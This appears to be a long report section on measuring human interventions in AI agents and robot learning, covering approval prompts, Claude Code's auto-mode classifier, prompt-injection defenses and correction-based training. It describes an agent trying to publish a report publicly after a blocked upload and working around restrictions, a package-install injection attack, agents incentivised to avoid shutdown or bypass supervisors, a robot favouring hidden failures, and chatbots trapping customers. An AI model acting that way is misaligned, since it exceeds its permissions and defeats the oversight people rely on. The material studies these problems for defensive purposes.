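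Prudentia gives the model the rules for each tool and tells it whether it has already read untrusted text. Before the model opens a variable, it must explain why and list the actions it plans to take afterwards. If the model only has to summarize an email, it can open the email without asking the user, because no consequential action follows. If consequential actions will follow, it can first ask the user to vouch for the email, as in the earlier example of an email with ten jobs.

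Kolluri and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with security rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
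| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Adding the rules to the basic agent cut approvals by a third without changing how many tasks it completed. This is the clearest evidence that needless requests fell, because only the agent's reason for asking changed.

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES varied by model. With o3-mini, it completed 9 percentage points more tasks without help, but approvals barely changed. With o4-mini, approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. Failed tasks could again account for some of the drop in approvals, but probably not most of it.

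The second benchmark is WASP, the web-browsing test mentioned earlier. It uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit in which attackers have planted instructions in posts. The basic agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia needed none, and no attack succeeded. But the agent could do these simple tasks without reading what other users had written. FIDES achieved similar results, so hiding untrusted text explains more of this result than Prudentia's planning does.

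Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop any action an attacker had caused. Most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study didn't stop such an action, so the basic agent is probably less safe in practice than the second assumption implies. The same inattention would make vouching risky, because Prudentia trusts any instructions hidden in an email the user has vouched for.

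The rules also cover only security. If a user asks the agent to pay $1,100 in rent and it enters $11,000, the payment goes through because no untrusted text is involved. An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to notice the error. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can replace human approval for security but not for catching mistakes like this one.

### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the person

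In Claude Code's auto mode, software handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched in March 2026, explained that the earlier approval prompts kept users from starting a large job and walking away. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, and the user can review and reverse them later. A language model serves as a classifier for all other actions, allowing or blocking each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

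When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

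The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about what the filter flagged. Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for both stages together:

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorized actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
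| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many unauthorized actions. In 10,000 actions, 10 of them unauthorized, it would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let one more unauthorized action through. After a needless block, the agent usually only has to try again, so the second stage is worth adding if the extra unauthorized action is a stray file edit, but it would do far more harm than good if that action deletes a company's database.

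The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later hired outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. That is a strong result for the models, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the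 time even with permission checks switched off.

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in an August 2026 post on his blog, he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command installs a second, malicious package that steals the user's data.

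This is a difficult case for a classifier that judges commands, because the command looks like routine setup. Auto mode has rules against running untrusted outside code, which might catch some such attacks. Willison would rather limit the data and tools that an agent can reach, so that an attack does little harm even if the classifier misses it. But according to Anthropic, users must configure these limits for each new capability, and some tasks need the access they remove.

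Auto mode clearly reduces needless requests, but it may also lose needed interventions, depending on how carefully the person it replaces reviewed actions. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. But for someone who reviews every action carefully, Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

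### When an agent should ask

A better agent doesn't stop asking questions altogether, because some questions save more time than they take. It should ask when:

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of the question

Suppose an agent is about to convert a database and has a 2% chance of having chosen the wrong one, a mistake that would take 500 minutes to fix. The expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes. Answering a question would take the developer 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. The break-even chance of error is 5/500, or 1%. At 0.5%, the expected loss would be only 2.5 minutes, and the question would be a needless request.

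If a developer trains the agent with a penalty for each intervention, the rule becomes:

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of the question + penalty

Adding a penalty equivalent to 10 minutes each time the agent asks for help raises the error risk at which asking becomes worthwhile from 1% to 3%, so the agent no longer asks when the risk is 2%. Over 100 such decisions, asking every time would take 500 minutes. Never asking would lead to an average of two errors, which would take up 1,000 minutes. The penalty therefore reduces interventions from 100 to about two, which are repairs, but doubles the total time spent.

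A penalty makes sense if it represents a real burden that the developer left out. If each question breaks someone's concentration and really takes 15 minutes of their time, the agent is right not to ask when the risk is 2%. The penalty does harm when it represents only the company's wish for a lower intervention rate.

The rule also assumes that the person gives the right answer. If the developer would notice the wrong database only 40% of the time, asking prevents an average loss of 4 minutes, which isn't worth a 5-minute interruption. In that case, making the question clearer would help more than asking it less often. The agent must also estimate its own risk well. An agent that puts a 2% risk at 0.5% won't ask even with no penalty for asking, so overconfidence can lower the intervention rate just as a penalty can.

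### Agents that learn to avoid being stopped

A penalty makes an agent less willing to ask, but an agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyzed this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, which reduces interventions to zero but leaves the more important job undone.

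Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The robot would keep going outside, and a person could keep bringing it in. Some learning methods already have this property. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of an action as:

reward + γ × value of the best next action

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A forced shutdown doesn't change which next action would have been best, so it doesn't bias the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it. An agent trained with Sarsa therefore learns that going outside leads to shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having the update use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

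The proof for these two methods requires a finite environment in which the agent can reach any situation from any other. The agent must keep trying every action, so some attempts to interrupt it have to fail early in training, though the share that succeed can rise toward 100%. The bias disappears only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong also couldn't say whether every kind of algorithm can be made safe in this way, and named policy search, which adjusts the agent's behavior directly, as an open case. This is a serious gap for today's agents because developers commonly train language models with policy search methods.

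The theory also assumes that the rewards are already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. In practice, many interruptions are corrections, and a coding agent that ignored them would repeat its mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat the interruption as information instead. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether an action would help or harm. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot's incentive to let the person decide is:

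Δ = expected value of letting the person decide − the larger of (expected value of acting, 0)

Suppose switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot, and an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting without permission is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A person who always decides correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot's incentive to leave its off switch working is therefore 9 − 4 = 5.

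Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the person decides rationally, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad. This may not hold if the person makes mistakes. If the person in the example decides correctly with probability q, letting them decide is worth 9q − 5(1 − q), which is more than acting alone is worth only if q is above about 64%. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to risk a mistaken shutdown.

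*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want, and even then it may not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model covers a single decision in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot could learn this some other way, it might disable its off switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself.

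The original game has no penalty for proposing an action. If a developer adds a penalty of 6 for each intervention to the example above, letting a perfectly rational person decide is worth only 3, while acting alone is still worth 4. The penalty gives the robot a reason to bypass its supervisor, even though its objective still includes the person's interests.

Both theories describe highly simplified agents, and neither can predict what a language model will do when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior, and in two of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

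### Customer-service bots that keep people away from staff

Companies can also prevent needed interventions even when the software doesn't learn to avoid them. Some judge a customer-service chatbot by its containment or deflection rate, the share of customers who never reach a human employee. A high rate saves money, but it can mean either that the bot solved customers' problems or that the customers gave up.

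In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the ten largest commercial banks all used chatbots in customer service, and that financial institutions increasingly used them as a cheaper alternative to staff. It warned that poor chatbots that block access to human support can lead to legal violations and worse service.

Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, described complaints from customers who got wrong information or got stuck in "circular arguments with a robot", according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*. Customers who were older or whose main language wasn't English could end up in a loop, unable to reach a person. The containment rate rises when these customers give up.

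These findings document the harm and the financial motive, but they don't show how much of the harm came from containment targets and how much from bad software. In *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, Small (2026) blames companies' priorities, arguing that if a company puts saving money ahead of helping customers, its chatbot will too. Small cites a Qualtrics report in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, a failure rate four times that of AI use in general.

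CX Today's *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers* distinguishes deflecting 70% of calls from resolving 70% of them to the customer's satisfaction, without a repeat contact or a transfer to staff. Suppose two bots each keep 70 of 100 customers from reaching a person, and one solves 65 of those customers' problems while the other solves 30. Both have a containment rate of 70%, but the first leaves five of those customers' problems unsolved and the second leaves 40.

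### Measures that expose false gains

To interpret a falling intervention rate, a company can also estimate how many errors people missed, for instance by rechecking a random sample of the work, as described earlier. In the example that opened this section, the estimate would help show whether missed errors had fallen from 5 to 3 or risen to 13.

Later repairs reveal errors that a reviewer might miss. A company could add the time people spend on these repairs, up to a fixed cutoff, to the time they spend on interventions. That total would show how the agent that never asks about the database takes up more time than it saves, because it causes 1,000 minutes of repairs and avoids 500 minutes of questions. For a customer-service bot, the equivalent is the number of people who contact the company again about the same problem. But some customers give up instead, so the company also has to ask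 customers whether the bot helped.

Severe harms need a separate count, as discussed earlier. Anthropic compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

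This is better evidence than a drop in the number of prompts, but people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be seriously harmful. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many sessions its systems flagged, and how many they didn't, in each mode.

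## Interventions as measurement and training data in robot learning

Robot researchers count interventions to see whether a robot is improving, and they also train the robot on what the person did. A robot attempts a task, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the computer stores the correction. The researchers then retrain the robot and measure the intervention rate again. If the person controlled the robot for 30% of the time before retraining and 10% afterwards, the researchers usually take that as progress. But the person also intervenes to teach the robot, so the rate can change for reasons other than how well the robot performs.

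Retraining changes the robot's policy, usually a neural network that chooses the next movement from camera images and joint positions. In the simplest method, behavioral cloning, the policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. A small mistake can then put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a bigger mistake. Takeovers are valuable because they supply examples from those situations.

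### Learning from a takeover

The most direct approach is to copy the corrective action. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, adapted an earlier method called DAgger, which passed control back and forth at random while the person showed what to do. People steer worse when the controls respond only some of the time. In HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated"), the person takes control when the situation looks unsafe and keeps it until they choose to hand it back. The policy then trains on the original demonstrations plus the person's actions during takeovers. A common loss for this kind of copying is:

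loss = −average of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action a in situation s. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to do what the person did.

Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between parked vehicles on a two-lane road. They started with 10,000 recorded driver actions and planned to add 2,000 in each of five rounds, but collected fewer in the last round because the driver seldom needed to take over. They then tested each method for about a kilometer on a real car with simulated obstacles. The car trained by behavioral cloning left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger car left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger car did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. A difference between none and one could easily be due to chance.

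Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of takeovers to set a danger threshold. They trained several networks and recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the driver stepped in. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per meter as cars that started below it.

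Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, made more use of that timing. Their system, Sirius, treats corrections as the most valuable data and the moments just before them as the least valuable, since the robot was probably doing something wrong. It sorts the data into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and the 15 robot actions before each takeover, which match the operator's reaction time of about two seconds. Each sample then gets a weight:

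weight = target share of its class / actual share of its class

loss = −average of [weight × log π(a | s)]

The target share of the training data is 50% for corrections and zero for the moments before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. For example, if the data is 10% corrections, 30% demonstrations, 55% ordinary robot actions and 5% moments before a takeover, each correction gets a weight of 5. Ordinary robot actions must then fall to 20% of the total, so each gets a weight of about 0.36.

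Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. After three rounds, its policies' success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods. The share of samples that came from interventions fell from round to round. With a person helping, the robot always succeeded in the end, so Liu and colleagues tested the policies without help to measure improvement.

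They also tried capping the stored data at 500 attempts out of more than 3,000 in one of the simulated tasks. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions did at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding attempts by age or at random did worse. Attempts that need no help count as the best results when interventions are used to measure reliability, but they seem to be the least useful training data.

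### The takeover as a penalty

Copying a person works poorly if the person does the task badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. In its example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting so close to a collision.

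RLIF uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that comes only from the decision to intervene:

reward = −1 for the step just before a takeover, 0 otherwise

objective = maximize the expected sum of γᵗ × reward at step t

As before, γ gives less weight to later rewards. The policy learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a takeover, even if the person's correction was clumsy.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with an artificial expert that scored about 15 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. The robot scored 25 when trained with HG-DAgger and 108 when trained with RLIF. They also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a person supervising. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance every time. On a cloth-unfolding task, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

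These results depend on people intervening for the right reasons. The artificial expert usually intervened when it estimated from its reference that its own action was better than the robot's by a set margin. When it intervened at random instead, the average score on a task with a robotic hand fell from 78 to 35.

The previous section described efforts to stop agents from learning to avoid interruptions. RLIF trains robots to avoid them, on the assumption that a robot can only do so by doing better work. This assumption can fail when operators miss many of the robot's failures. A robot might have two ways to insert a part. The first goes visibly wrong 10% of the time, and the operator always steps in. The second damages the part 20% of the time, but the damage is hard to see, so the operator steps in for only 40% of the failures. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the average penalty is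 0.10 for the first way and 0.08 for the second, so the robot learns to prefer the one that fails twice as often. Its intervention rate also falls, so someone has to inspect the finished parts to detect the problem.

### Combining corrections with a reward for success

HIL-SERL, from the University of California, Berkeley, rewards the robot for finishing the task and uses corrections to help it find out how. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first train a classifier to recognize success from camera images. The robot gets a reward when the classifier detects a finished task and nothing otherwise. One network then learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward after taking action a in situation s, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates:

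estimate loss = average of [Q(s, a) − (r + γ × Q(s′, a′))]²

policy loss = −average of [Q(s, a) + α × randomness of the policy]

Here, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The first loss makes each estimate consistent with the one that follows it. The α term in the second loss keeps the robot trying different actions.

HIL-SERL uses human corrections as training data. It draws half of each training batch from a store of demonstrations and half from a store of recent experience. Corrections go into both stores, but the robot's own actions go only into the store of recent experience. The policy therefore trains on corrections often, but it can depart from them if it finds a better approach.

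Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of attempts and a comparable number of interventions, then tested both methods over 100 trials per task. These are four of the results:

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
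| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

By the rule of three, 100 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, but the gap between the methods is still far too large to be due to chance. Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, while a third task, flipping an object in a pan, still reached 100%.

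Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an attempt when a person controls the robot. In the tasks they plotted, the rate fell to zero under HIL-SERL but didn't fall consistently under HG-DAgger.

### Robots that decide when to call

In all these methods, someone has to watch the robot constantly. ThriftyDAgger instead lets the robot call for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two triggers:

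call if novelty(s) > δ or risk(s) > β

Novelty measures how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of finishing the task, where later success counts for less. Both triggers are necessary because a robot can fail even in familiar situations, such as when threading a ring over a peg.

The user chooses a budget, for example calls for help in 1% of time steps. The software sets each threshold so that only the most novel or risky 1% of the situations the robot has already visited would exceed it. In a simulated ring-and-peg task with this budget, novelty triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The user's budget largely determines the intervention rate, so if the software recalculates the thresholds after each round, a much better robot may call about as often as the old one.

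Hoque and colleagues tested each policy without help and then with help, using HG-DAgger and a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty trigger as comparisons. Their intervention counts cover successful attempts only:

| Method | Interventions per training attempt | Success without help | Interventions per attempt with help available | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 57 of 100 | 1.15 | 20 of 20 |
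| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 73 of 100 | 1.35 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 49 of 100 | 0.33 | 12 of 20 |

The version without the novelty trigger had by far the lowest intervention rate in the assisted tests, but it was the worst of the three, failing 8 of its 20 attempts. Comparing only intervention rates would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

ThriftyDAgger's calls were also longer. People performed 43.6 actions per training attempt, compared with 20.3 under HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as:

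burden = number of interventions × (cost of switching + actions per intervention)

By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch is as much of a burden as about 38 actions. That may well be true for someone who has to stop writing a report, but probably not for someone already watching the robot. The formula also leaves out the effort of watching, which HG-DAgger requires throughout.

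In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game when no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the players found 33 pairs. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method in which robots also call for help, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), still lists interventions triggered by a robot's uncertainty among the immature parts of the field.

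### Sharing people among many robots

When there are far more robots than people, someone or something has to decide which robot gets help. While fan-out counts robots per person, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, measure how much a fleet achieves for the help it receives:

return on human effort = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. Reward measures the robots' progress on their tasks, and human time includes only time spent helping. Unlike an intervention rate, this measure gets worse if the robots achieve less with the same help.

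Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score and assigns people to help the robots with the highest scores. Hoque and colleagues' version puts robots that can't continue first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. They tested it on 100 simulated robots and on four real arms that pushed blocks with help from two remote operators. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the comparison methods.

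For an initial period, though, this version leaves stuck robots idle. People steer the other robots instead, because those corrections improve the shared policy more than resetting a robot that will soon fail again. An intervention count from this period would reflect the teaching plan rather than the robots' reliability, since the stuck robots get no help.

Because the measure is a ratio, a fleet can also score higher while doing less work. Take two fleets of 100 robots, each with ten people. The first earns 50,000 units of reward with 4,999 steps of help, for a return of 0.1 × 50,000/(1 + 4,999) = 1. The second earns only 5,000 units with 49 steps of help, for a return of 10. A company should therefore look at total output as well.

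### Corrections for general-purpose robots

Each of the earlier methods trained a policy for a particular task. By 2025, researchers were applying the same ideas to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, which trains these models on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's unassisted attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes.

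RECAP first trains a network to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. It uses those predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the others "negative". The policy then trains on all the data, both with and without the labels:

loss = −average of [log π(a | s) + α × log π(a | s, label)]

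When the robot is deployed, the policy receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went well. Human corrections always get the "positive" label, whatever their estimated advantage.

For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an expert ready to step in. The number of boxes finished per hour dropped after the first round but doubled after the second. The final policy folded and labeled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Because both rounds used both kinds of attempt, the results don't show how much the corrections contributed. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of unassisted practice alone raised output per hour by 50%.

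Amin and colleagues note that interventions disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even when experts make them, and don't fix subtler faults such as slowness. RECAP uses corrections mainly to remove large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and leaves finer improvements to unassisted practice. The researchers measured progress by success rate and successful tasks per hour. The second measure penalizes a robot that avoids mistakes by moving slowly.

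Others have adopted the approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a different model for humanoid robots in shops, and also labels every correction "positive". *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) collects unassisted attempts by deployed robots and adds corrections around their failures. HIL-SERL also has successors, including HAPO, which, according to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), uses interventions to steer vision-language-action models away from unsatisfactory motions.

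Newer work also uses the moments before a takeover, which Sirius discards. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trains one detector on situations during corrections and another on the situations just before them. In ten unassisted runs, the second detector activated every time and the first never did, because a robot on its own doesn't reach the situations a person steers it into. The second detector anticipated only 17 of 36 new takeovers in a marker-insertion task.

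### Why a falling curve has several causes

The intervention rate falls during training partly because operators plan to step in less over time. In the HIL-SERL experiments, they deliberately intervened often at the start, to show the robot how to finish from many positions, and less often as it improved. Luo and colleagues present the falling rate as evidence that the policy needed less correction. It probably did, since it later succeeded without help, but the rate would have fallen somewhat anyway.

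A hypothetical example shows how much the reasons for intervening can matter. In the first hour, a person controls the robot for 30% of the time: 10% to rescue it from failures, 12% to demonstrate techniques and 8% out of caution. By the fourth hour, the person has stopped demonstrating and become less cautious, so rescues take up 8% of the time and caution 2%. The intervention rate has fallen by two thirds, but the time spent on rescues has fallen by only a fifth.

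Researchers also collect data in the situations the robot handles worst. If they keep starting it in awkward positions, the intervention rate may stay high even though the robot has become reliable in ordinary ones. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies when and why people correct a robot, partly so that future robots can choose movements that prompt informative corrections or avoid unnecessary ones, which could also change the rate.

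With practice, the operator also gets better at the controls, which shortens each takeover, and learns which wobbles the robot recovers from. Liu and colleagues used only one operator for each task, and warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. They also call the share of intervention samples a simplistic measure of workload.

Better displays can also change the number of interventions. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a headset display that shows the robot's planned motion, so people can take over when they see an error coming. This could prevent damage, but it will also produce takeovers for errors that might never have happened.

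Researchers often compare methods in simulation using artificial supervisors, which may intervene at the wrong times. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed real corrections and found that people intervene when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often poor. Common models of intervention don't match this behavior. When the artificial supervisor instead intervened when progress stalled, the rankings of learning methods were closer to those from tests with real people. A robot that moves steadily toward the wrong goal might therefore attract fewer interventions than one that hesitates before doing the right thing.

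A larger fall in intervention rate doesn't by itself show that a robot needs less help at the end, because it may have started from a higher rate. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system that detects robots' failures and shares control with people, reports that the system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But the system needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, because of a feature that rewinds the robot.

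Success rates during training can overstate how well a policy would do alone, because people rescue attempts that would have failed. Luo and colleagues warn that this probably inflates HG-DAgger's success curve.

### Testing apart from training

Researchers can separate measurement from training by freezing the policy during tests, starting every version from the same set of positions, and keeping test data out of the training set. Many already do this when measuring success rates. ThriftyDAgger, for example, includes tests without human help, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) evaluates its final policies without human intervention on five real tasks.

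Testing a robot without help measures its unassisted completion rate, but not how much help it would need in use. Measuring that requires a second set of runs in which people may intervene only under a fixed rule. For example, the supervisor could step in only if the robot is about to damage something or has made no progress for 20 seconds, then hand back control as soon as it can continue. The supervisor shouldn't know which version of the robot is running, since someone who expects the new one to be better may wait longer before intervening. The operators should be experienced, or each should test every version in a random order, so that their own improvement isn't mistaken for the robot's.

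Software could apply the rule more consistently than a person. ThriftyDAgger's triggers would work if the researchers used the same thresholds, and the same networks for estimating novelty and risk, for every version. If each version set its own thresholds, the intervention rate would again mostly reflect the budget. A fixed trigger can still miss new kinds of failure, so the researchers would also need to check the finished work.

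Separate tests take time that researchers could spend on training. In their real-world experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the best version of each policy 32 trials. If a robot succeeds in 24 of 32, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 57% to 89%, so a modest improvement between rounds would be hard to detect.

Some robots, such as a car on a public road, can't safely run without a human supervisor. For these robots, a takeover can end the test run and count as a failure. The result still depends on the supervisor's judgment, but not on how long they keep control or what they demonstrate.

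### Training language-model agents on corrections

Developers already use reinforcement learning to fit language models to people's preferences, usually by having people compare finished answers. Mid-task corrections are harder to use, and evidence about how companies use them is less detailed than in robotics. In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on Claude Code sessions with users' permission. Those sessions contain corrections, but permission to train on them doesn't show how the company uses them. In a 2026 study of web agents, Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when a user would step in. Their method resembles ThriftyDAgger's triggers more than HG-DAgger's copying, because the models learn when people intervene rather than what they do.

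The robot methods don't transfer easily to coding agents. A robot's supervisor usually reacts within seconds, so Sirius can attribute the error to the last 15 actions before the intervention. A coding agent may misread a request at step 3 and work smoothly until the user notices at step 60, or its bug may go unnoticed until a customer finds it the next day. In the first case, Sirius's rule would drop steps 45 to 59 from the training data, though they may have been a competent attempt at the wrong job, and keep the misreading. RLIF could in principle trace the penalty back to step 3, but only after many similar sessions, and coding tasks vary far more than attempts to insert the same peg.

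A robot correction is also an action the robot could have taken itself. Physical Intelligence's robot arms receive 50 commands a second, so a ten-second takeover provides 500 examples of what to do. A user who types "only fix the double charge" to a coding agent provides one sentence, and the developer still has to work out which edits would have satisfied it. A user who edits the code by hand comes closest to a robot takeover, but the edit may combine a correction with a new idea.

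The reason for stopping an agent is often unclear too. At least 19% of the Claude Code interruptions described earlier had little to do with the quality of the agent's work. RLIF's rule would penalize the agent for each of those, even though it had done nothing wrong. Rewarding approvals is no safer. Most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study approved a dangerous command, so an agent trained to treat every approval as a success could learn that such commands are acceptable. Labeling every human correction "positive", as RECAP does, is less risky because a trained operator is watching and acting at the time.

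Separate testing, however, should be easier for software agents than for robots. A developer can copy a project, start each version of an agent from the same files and run it a hundred times without wearing out any hardware. Runs with human help still take up supervisors' time, and different supervisors will answer the same question from the agent differently.

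## Proposals for reporting and checking intervention rates

A company that runs AI agents holds the logs, decides what counts as an intervention, and benefits from publishing a low rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the same problem with self-driving cars, where the organization with the best access to the evidence often has the largest stake in the conclusion. Reporting still has to involve the company, since nobody else knows how much work its agents did.

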